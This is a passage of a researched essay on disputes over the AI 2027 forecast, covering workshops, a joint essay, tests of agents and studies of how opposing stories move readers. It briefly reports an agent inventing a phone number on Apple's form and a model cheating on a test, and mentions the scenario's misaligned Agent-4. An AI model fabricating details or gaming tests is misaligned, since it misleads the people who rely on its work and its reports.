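Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that AI progress tends to slow itself down because start-ups turn into sluggish service companies, chips that serve customers aren't free for research, and the public turns against the technology. He expected the AI 2027 team to reply that the decisive progress would happen out of public view, but argued that investors wouldn't pay for ever larger computers without seeing successful products. The team said the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors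 paying for that long. It cited Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors had valued at $30 billion before it made a product.

Both of these answers depend on the explosion being fast. If Newman is right and the century shrinks to five years, a lead of a few months matters much less, and investors would have to rely on demonstrations for much longer. The three critics attacked different parts of the story, but the replies to Harms and Leicht depend on the claim that Newman disputed. A group comparing scenarios can look for such dependencies by asking which other claim each answer relies on.

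Some objections really were separate. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a data centre by 15–17%. The team replied that the computing power behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year, so 17% is about six weeks of growth. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 does nothing when its developers catch it. Kokotajlo had considered this before publication and kept the plot, partly because an AI that excels at research might still be poor at office politics.

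### The public debates

Kapoor debated Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Narayanan debated Kokotajlo. A blogger who leans towards Narayanan and Kapoor writes in *On different worldviews* that the two camps' debate left too little time for the questions their disagreement depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor report better results from moderated conversations that participants edit before publication, a format they had tried eight to ten times in a year. People are more willing to ask a stupid question when they know they can cut it later.

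In the written exchanges, by contrast, the two sides had plenty of room but engaged little with each other's arguments. Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor at length, but they declined to reply point by point because they didn't share his cruxes. *AI is not normal technology*, another rebuttal published in 2026, repeated many of the arguments in Alexander's reply, as its writer learned only afterwards. Its newer evidence may have been useful, but the two sides were no closer to discussing the same question.

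### The workshop of July 2025

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed-door workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. It lasted a day and a half and included people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team, Kapoor and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, they spent the time looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

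Other evidence suggests this wasn't just politeness. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic forecast that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, would not speed up software projects much, and would have taken few jobs outside specific fields. A member of the AI 2027 team, commenting on the LessWrong copy, agreed with most of the list as a median expectation but objected to the claim that AI couldn't tell a novel funny joke.

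But the workshop result depended on who was there. Larsen's median for strong AGI was four years later than the date in the story's title. A participant who expected the story to come true on schedule would have quickly found a near-term disagreement.

Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. They describe four pictures, two of them adapted from diagrams by Kapoor. The last column below is an inference from the indicators they recommend collecting.

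| Picture | What happens as AI takes over more AI research | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each advance speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way | Progress speeds up as AI's share of the work grows |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the research, but the gains are too small to build on one another | AI's share grows and progress doesn't speed up |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do set the overall pace | The same tasks stay with people year after year |
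| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Researchers' jobs keep changing, but companies still need them |

All four are hard to tell apart early on because each allows AI to automate a lot of programming first. Toner and colleagues also found that each side could explain away evidence against its view. When AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress see poor software that somebody will soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum, while those who expect slow progress think AI is running out of tasks that are easy to specify and check.

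Most workshop participants agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now, though they differed widely on how likely it is.

### What the two teams agreed on

Carlini then wrote the first draft of a joint essay from conversations at the workshop and elsewhere, and the two teams rewrote it until it represented their views. The essay came out in November 2025 and lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are mainly about what AI will do, and the other six are mainly about policy. Most of them stop just before a point on which the teams disagree.

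| Both teams accept | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI | The AI 2027 team thinks it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon | How much the scores show about real jobs |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at simple tasks like booking a flight | The AI 2027 team thinks somebody will probably fix this within ten years, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer |
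| AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | The AI 2027 team expects something far bigger soon afterwards |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards would hold against a superhuman AI |
| Today's AI should not control critical systems | Whether it ever should, which the AI 2027 team thinks possible after rigorous proof of safety |

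They also agree that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agrees "only barely". They expect that in early 2029 most people will still have jobs and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. Both want outside audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. Both think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

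Several of these agreements are weaker than their headings suggest. The heading on benchmarks says that most will "likely" saturate soon, but the detailed version says only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Similarly, none of the five would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight in 2029. People with very different expectations can agree that something is possible, so these statements don't show whether or how much the five differ in the probabilities they would assign. Each of them could have shown this by giving a probability for each statement.

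The policy agreements are more solid, because people can support the same audit for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of agreement matters more than shared beliefs. They also say that even the easy measures will be hard to put into practice.

### The laboratory or the world

The remaining disagreement was about where strong AGI could come from. The AI 2027 team expects progress to speed up dramatically once AIs fully automate AI research, which they could do inside a company with computers and data. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build strong AGI that way, for instance by training ever larger language models. In their view, what an AI can do depends on its surroundings as well as its design, so strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it could learn.

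This is a much better candidate for a crux than the date of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. If AIs fully automated AI research and progress hardly sped up, the AI 2027 team would presumably have to give up the step its other answers rely on.

Toner and colleagues make the question more specific. Some people at the workshop found it obvious that an AI able to do AI research could learn almost anything else. Others thought it would need costly new data for each field. They name two things that would help decide between these views. One is sample efficiency, meaning how few examples an AI needs to learn a new task. The other is how much a field depends on sequential experiments, where even the best expert has to wait for one result before planning the next step.

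A reader who commented on the joint essay put the first of these in numbers by asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor really thought it extremely unlikely that AI would learn to book complicated trips from 10 examples instead of 10,000. Forecasters can make predictions about that, and the answer could be tested within a couple of years. Another reader asked what evidence would most change each side's mind in the next two or three years, which the essay doesn't cover.

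### Why the middle is hard to occupy

Many people have tried to find a position between the two camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is difficult because each view is a consistent account of how technology changes society, not one end of a scale, and a combination of the two may be contradictory. They accept that if they are wrong, they are probably entirely wrong. They also object to having their view called the skeptical extreme, since they compare AI to electricity, and suggest that their view may already be the middle ground.

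Narayanan and Kapoor use a disagreement about forecasting to show how hard it is to understand one worldview from inside another. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that evolution on the African savanna had not shaped humans to be the best possible forecasters, so there was no reason to think humans were near the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor count tools, data and training as part of human ability. They think a team of forecasters with good software can already get nearly everything out of the available information, and that better AI would help that team too. After reading Alexander's reply several times, they still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him.

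Much of this disagreement came from a definition, and the two sides could clear that part up by agreeing on a contest between humans and AI. They would first have to agree on whether the human team may use AI, because Alexander might be thinking of people against AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor might be thinking of people using AI against AI alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the middle ground is also too strong by their own account. In the same guide, they say their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap. A reader can therefore take a consistent position between the camps, accepting that AI will spread slowly but doubting that people could easily control it. The joint essay describes another such position, in which AI is a normal technology for some years and then stops being one. Someone with this view can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about 2028 and with the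 AI 2027 team about 2040.

### Whether the story or the meetings located the disagreement

The story worked well for finding weak steps because it made specific claims. Newman could object to a particular speed-up the team had published, and Harms could object to the story having a single leading company. But most of these critics were willing to argue on the story's terms. For the other camp, the meetings and joint drafting seem to have mattered more, since Alexander's long written reply had left Narayanan and Kapoor unsure what he disagreed with.

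The meetings helped mainly by ruling out the near term as the source of disagreement. The remaining disagreement was not new, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that obstacles outside an AI's design would limit it, and Newman had pointed to the same part of the story in a reply. Meeting in person got both sides to say that this was where they disagreed. But the meetings weren't solely responsible, because everyone involved had read the story and the essay first and might have found less to discuss without them.

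### Evidence that could arrive in time

If the two camps agree about the next few years, events in those years may not show which is right until it is too late to prepare. Newman wrote in 2026 that the two views barely diverge before strong AGI. In the comments on Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, Lifland objected that there would be plenty of evidence earlier. He worried that it wouldn't change people's minds, because it would need careful interpretation and might include no single decisive piece. Newman accepted that his wording had been too strong.

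Their discussion of AI companies' revenue then illustrated the problem. Both accepted a figure of about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together, but they compared it with different things. Lifland thought its rapid growth showed that businesses were managing to use AI, and deserved far more weight than stories of firms that struggled to. Newman thought the figure was astonishing for such a young technology, but low for systems that did so well on benchmarks.

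AI companies probably have the best evidence. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments to having ideas and setting direction. They knew of benchmarks for the two lower rungs but none for the two upper ones, where the four pictures differ most. They suggest tracking the size of the tasks companies give to AI, how long companies use models before releasing them, and how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance.

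Companies publish such information when it suits them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. In their letter, the employees claim that the companies are close to fully automating this research. Outsiders can hardly check that claim because, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, public disclosure about AI development remains minimal.

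The two teams ended their joint essay by promising to develop metrics that would distinguish their futures. By October 2026 they seem not to have published any under that description. The closest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* as a series of long, messy tests in the real world. The paper's authors include Narayanan, Newman and Toner, but nobody from the AI 2027 team.

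In the first test, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. It built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of some login details. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, and the app has a sound switch that does nothing. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and checking on Apple's decision cost about $975.

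Both camps could cite this result. The agent completed a bureaucratic process that many people would have expected it to fail, but its own work took about 0.3% of the total time, so an infinitely fast agent would have finished hardly any sooner. This is another example of Amdahl's law, although waiting for Apple is very different from doing research.

Kapoor and colleagues designed CRUX to find out the most an agent can do under good conditions, as an early warning, not to distinguish the two futures. This test wouldn't distinguish them, because the teams disagree about how quickly AI can learn a new field and how reliable it will be there, and a single success is little evidence about either. Kapoor and colleagues plan a later test on the automation of AI research, which could do more to distinguish the futures if they invite the AI 2027 team to say beforehand what each result would mean.

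### The shared predictions in 2026

The evidence so far supports the prediction about benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues write that AI is rapidly saturating benchmarks, and that the successors to several popular tests are already nearing their limits. They also cite an Anthropic report that found its Mythos Preview model had saturated many of the company's most concrete tests. But Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote both this paper and the joint essay, so they are partly judging their own forecast.

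The scores can also be too low or too high. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers, which makes AI look worse than it is. It also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes AI look better than it is. The scores therefore don't give either camp much support.

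The prediction that AI would still fail at mundane tasks has held up so far. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents could work for long stretches on programming projects but remained brittle at on-screen tasks such as booking a flight. The essay made this prediction for the end of 2029, so there is plenty of time for it to prove wrong.

The prediction that AI won't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 will be harder to grade, and people are most likely to disagree about results in mathematics. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim and that the result is new.

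If new theorems by an AI survive such checks before 2029, all five authors may have been wrong. They could reply that mathematics isn't science in the sense they meant, or that an AI doesn't work independently if people choose its problems. The essay doesn't define "science" or "independently". The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence for the forecast because they had talked to many of the same people and looked at the same benchmarks. The American agencies and Team B also agreed on a mistaken estimate, as both thought Soviet missiles were more accurate than they were.

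Verified proofs would still not settle the dispute over how much laboratory experiments and real-world delays limit AI research. Pure mathematics was Greenblatt's example of research that needs no experiments, and it is the field where an AI can most easily check its own work. The AI 2027 team could take the proofs as a sign that AI is ready for original research. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that proving a theorem doesn't require waiting for a patient to recover or a factory to be built. A result in medicine or materials science, where the AI had to plan its second experiment around the outcome of its first, would test their disagreement much better.

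## Whether opposing stories move readers together or apart

A small group of specialists debated and wrote together about AI 2027, but most other readers presumably read it alone. Reading two opposing scenarios might bring people closer together because each has heard the other side's case, or push them further apart because each finds only one of the stories convincing. Psychologists and political scientists have argued about which happens since the 1970s, mostly with experiments on subjects such as the death penalty and gun control.

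### Evidence that readers move apart

In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't, along with criticisms of each. The students then rated how convincing the studies were and how far their views had moved, on scales from −8 to 8.

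Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran the same procedure online with 118 people. Their results appear beside the original ones in the online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020).

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that executions deter murder | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
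| Study finding that they don't | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in own support for the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, an effect called biased assimilation. Both also reported that the same mixed evidence had strengthened their original opinion.

One reason may be that people look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, thought of more ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. A skeptic will probably check the electricity figures in AI 2027, while someone who already expects an intelligence explosion may not.

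*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports a more recent experiment outside the laboratory. The researchers surveyed 1,652 Americans who used Twitter at least three times a week and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side, though participants didn't know this in advance.

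Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Democrats became more liberal by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. Bail and colleagues also estimate an effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who could answer every question about the messages, but only 53 Republicans could. The method assumes that the account affected only people who paid attention, so it attributes the same small average change to fewer people. The larger estimate is therefore not separate evidence of a strong effect.

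### Evidence that readers follow the information

Lord, Ross and Lepper had no comparison group, and they asked students to report their own change of mind. Either choice could mislead. For example, a student who dislikes a study may say in protest that it pushed them the other way.

Guess and Coppock (2018) addressed this problem in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* by varying the evidence at random. They gave some people two studies supporting the claim that the death penalty deters crime, others two studies against it, and others a mixture or inconclusive studies. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading. People who read two studies in favour of deterrence ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in it than people who read two against, and this was true of both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. The 118 people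 who had reported moving apart were one of the groups in this experiment.

Their other two experiments covered gun control, with 2,122 people, and the minimum wage, with 1,169. The second number comes from *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several details but leaves the conclusions unchanged. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. The gun-control experiment, run within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, changed people's views very little. Its clearest effect was that evidence against gun laws reduced support for stricter ones by about eight percentage points among people who had favoured them.

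Corrections of false claims give a similar result. A 2010 study found that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. They told Poynter (2016) that they didn't reject the research on biased reasoning. People accepted a correction more readily when it embarrassed the other side, but most moved at least partway toward it whichever side it embarrassed.

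Older studies are consistent with this. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on the death penalty when people reported their own attitude change, and it was generally stronger among those with extreme views. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes a moderate opinion extreme, but not often. Some apparent polarization came from people who began neutral and took a position for the first time. Many people reading their first AI scenario are probably in that situation.

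### How both can be true

Much of the conflict between the findings disappears once we separate how people judge evidence from what they believe afterwards. Someone can call a study badly designed and still think its conclusion is slightly more likely than before. Biased assimilation is well established, since it appeared strongly in both the 1979 study and its replication, but there is much less support for the claim that it usually pushes people's beliefs further apart.

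*Stories in Action*, a review of research on stories in public policy, distinguishes beliefs, which are expectations about how likely things are, from attitudes, which are favour or disfavour towards something. In the death-penalty experiment, supporters and opponents changed their beliefs about deterrence by about the same amount. Their attitudes to the death penalty moved less, by about 0.7 points for supporters and 0.2 for opponents. Likewise, a reader of AI 2027 could come to think fast progress is more likely without becoming keener on regulation or fonder of the people who want it.

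The source and the setting matter as well. Guess and Coppock's participants saw graphs, study summaries or short videos in a single session. Bail's participants saw a month of messages from prominent members of the other party, and annoyance with those people may explain some of the effect. Bail and colleagues also can't rule out that seeing more political messages from either side would have had the same effect. Readers may treat a scenario as information if they see it as a set of forecasts, but may not if they see it as the manifesto of a group they distrust.

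However, readers may not converge even when there is no backlash. Suppose a skeptic thinks an AI catastrophe is 5% likely, a worried reader thinks it is 40% likely, and a frightening story raises both estimates by five points. Neither has resisted the story, but they are still 35 points apart. If an equally strong story about slow progress then lowers both estimates by five points, they return to 5% and 40%.

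The minimum-wage experiment comes closest to testing a pair of opposing stories. About 720 people watched one video for a higher minimum wage and one against it, while 93 watched unrelated videos. On a seven-point scale of support for a higher wage, the spread of opinion (standard deviation) was 1.64 among those who watched unrelated videos, and 1.64, 1.90, 1.93 and 2.09 in the four groups that saw both sides, depending on who presented the videos. The largest increase was statistically significant. So hearing both sides may have spread opinions out a little, although Guess and Coppock point out that this can happen even if nobody moves against the evidence, because some people move further than others.

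People can also move apart for good reasons if they disagree about what an event means. Both sides' scenarios might include an AI accident that kills a few hundred people. In an invented example, one reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and thinks such an accident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, so learning that it has happened raises their estimate to 46%. Another reader starts at 5% and thinks such accidents are twice as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe, because they frighten governments into acting. Their estimate falls to about 2.6%. The disagreement about what accidents mean is a better crux than whether one will happen.

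### Whether stories persuade more than arguments

So far, the experiments have mostly used arguments and data. A scenario is a story, and readers absorbed in a story may be less able or willing to argue with it. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation.

*The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, a study of terrorist propaganda, reports that several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have found that stories move people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the view in the story. The size of the effect is less certain. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* examined stories designed to improve people's health and found small to moderate effects, but the results varied greatly between studies, and for several outcomes the true effect could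 be close to zero.

It is also unclear whether stories work better than plain statements. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reviews attempts to correct misinformation and calls the evidence on corrections in story form inconclusive. Studies that found an effect often compared the story with no correction, rather than with the same facts in ordinary prose. Studies that found none used short social-media posts, which give readers little time to become absorbed. A more general re-analysis reaches the conclusion stated in its title, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*.

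Obvious fiction may persuade less. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about government conspiracies, and found no increase in belief in real-world conspiracies. But their first experiment had only 37 viewers and a comparison group of 41, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, and most effects in this field are smaller. Unlike AI 2027, the episode also wasn't presented as a forecast.

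Stories may do more to make a risk feel close than to make it seem likely. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about their own life in a world where a distant policy risk had come true. One experiment was on science funding, with 1,007 people, and the other was on attacks on satellites, with 894. The risk felt closer to the story writers than to people who read an expert's short account of it, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The gap was wider between the story writers and people who wrote about something unrelated, at 0.80 and 0.90, so the expert's account must also have made the risk feel closer. A study of AI scenarios should measure both how close a risk feels and how likely readers think it is.

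Stories could also change how readers see their opponents. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 studies of political disagreement. People respected opponents more when the opponents explained their view through a personal experience than when they cited facts. The most effective experiences were relevant to the issue and involved harm. In disagreements that weren't about moral questions, facts earned as much respect as personal experiences.

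Nobody can write about 2030 from personal experience, but it may help for writers to add experiences they have had to their scenarios. A skeptic could describe a software project that took three years to reach its users, and a worried researcher could describe catching a model cheating on a test. Whether this would work depends partly on whether the dispute about AI is factual, such as when it will automate research, or moral, such as whether companies have the right to take the risk.

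### What happened to readers and listeners on AI

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience about AI risk before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

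About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies proceed largely unimpeded, and their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They were already very worried compared with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose median estimate was 5%.

| How much people already knew about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
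|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event moved the groups' estimates apart. The estimates were similar on arrival, but afterwards newcomers gave higher ones than people who knew more. Newcomers' confidence also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of discussion.

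The evidence is weak. There was no comparison group, two people account for all the movement among experts, and some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, Soares, who was also one of the two researchers. People chose from seven ranges instead of giving a number, so a small change of mind could count as 20 points. Still, it is plausible that newcomers move most, because they have fewer other arguments to weigh against a new one. They are also most likely to encounter AI risk through a single vivid scenario.

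Hearing two opposed sides may protect people from this. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after talking to AI. In some sessions two AI systems argued opposite sides, and in others a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

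| Share of correct judgements | Alone | After two debaters | Alone | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The debate helped both groups by about seven points. The single adviser did the most damage among people with mainstream views, who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% after a debate. When the adviser disputed their correct answer, only 39.5% kept it. People changed their answers less often after a debate, but more of them moved towards the truth. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better.

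For skeptical participants, the advantage of the debate over the single adviser was small enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment also had an answer key, and the AI systems could cite published sources, so a debater could show that a rival had misquoted a study about masks. Two scenarios set in 2035 have no answer key or published sources that could show which is wrong. Still, the result suggests that people are easier to mislead when they hear only one side, even if they began with sound views.

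Two other studies come closer to testing scenarios. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future, AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of alignment fears, Bill Joy's warning about other technologies, or an ordinary news article about AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks, to check that a single reading session could shift anyone's views. Neither study gave readers a story from each camp. The experts' four texts also differed in author, subject and style, so any difference in their effects couldn't be attributed to the story form.

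### A trial that would answer the question

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of rival AI scenarios. It would not be hard to run. The researchers would randomly give each reader one of the following, all about 6,000 words long:

- **One story.** Half of these readers get a fast scenario and half get a slow one. The two halves need separate analysis, because their effects could cancel out.
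- **A pair.** Readers get a shorter version of both stories, in random order.
- **A branching story.** A shared opening leads to a fast ending and a slow one.
- **A table of forecasts.** Readers get the same dates and probabilities from both camps, with short explanations but no plot.

Each camp should write its own story. Before reading, readers would estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and of strong AGI by 2035. They would give new estimates right after reading and again four weeks later, because the effect of a vivid story may fade, or may last after readers have forgotten its source.

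The trial would need three other measures. To test calibration, readers would forecast ten events whose outcomes will be known within a year. To test understanding, they would name the event that would most change the other camp's mind, and members of that camp would grade the answers without knowing what each reader had read. Readers would also rate how warmly they feel towards people in the other camp, from 0 to 100.

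The number of readers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × (25/5)², or about 390 readers in each group. They would need to recruit about 2,600 people for five groups, counting the two halves of the first as separate, if a quarter of readers drop out before the four-week follow-up.

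That is enough to show whether one version moves readers more than another, but not whether a version brings the two camps closer together. Testing that means comparing the gaps between camps, and each gap combines the uncertainty of two smaller groups. If half the readers come from each camp, detecting a five-point change in the gap takes four times as many people as detecting a five-point difference between versions.

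| What the researchers want to detect | Readers in each group | If they adjust for answers before reading |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point difference in average belief | 390 | 200 |
| A 3-point difference in average belief | 1,090 | 560 |
| A 5-point difference in the gap between camps | 1,570 | 800 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's answers before and after reading, which cuts the number of readers needed roughly in half. This is a good reason to ask the questions twice, but people who have just written down 5% may be reluctant to change it. The researchers could check for this by asking some readers only afterwards.

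The results could test the three claims about rival scenarios separately. If readers of the pair of stories are better than readers of the table at naming the other camp's crux, stories help to locate disagreements. If the gap between the camps or their dislike of each other grows more after the pair than after the table, stories entrench disagreements. If a single story changes readers' probabilities much more than a table with the same forecasts, the persuasion comes from the plot. If all three happen, an organiser would have to decide how much extra hostility to accept for a better understanding of the disagreement.

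A trial would also make people read stories they might never choose. Outside a trial, many skeptics will skip AI 2027, and many worried readers will skip a dull account of hospital procurement. Anyone who publishes rival scenarios together could study this cheaply by recording which one visitors open first, whether they open the other, and how their estimates change. AI 2027's website had almost one million early visitors, so it could have filled the basic trial if fewer than one in 300 had agreed to take part.
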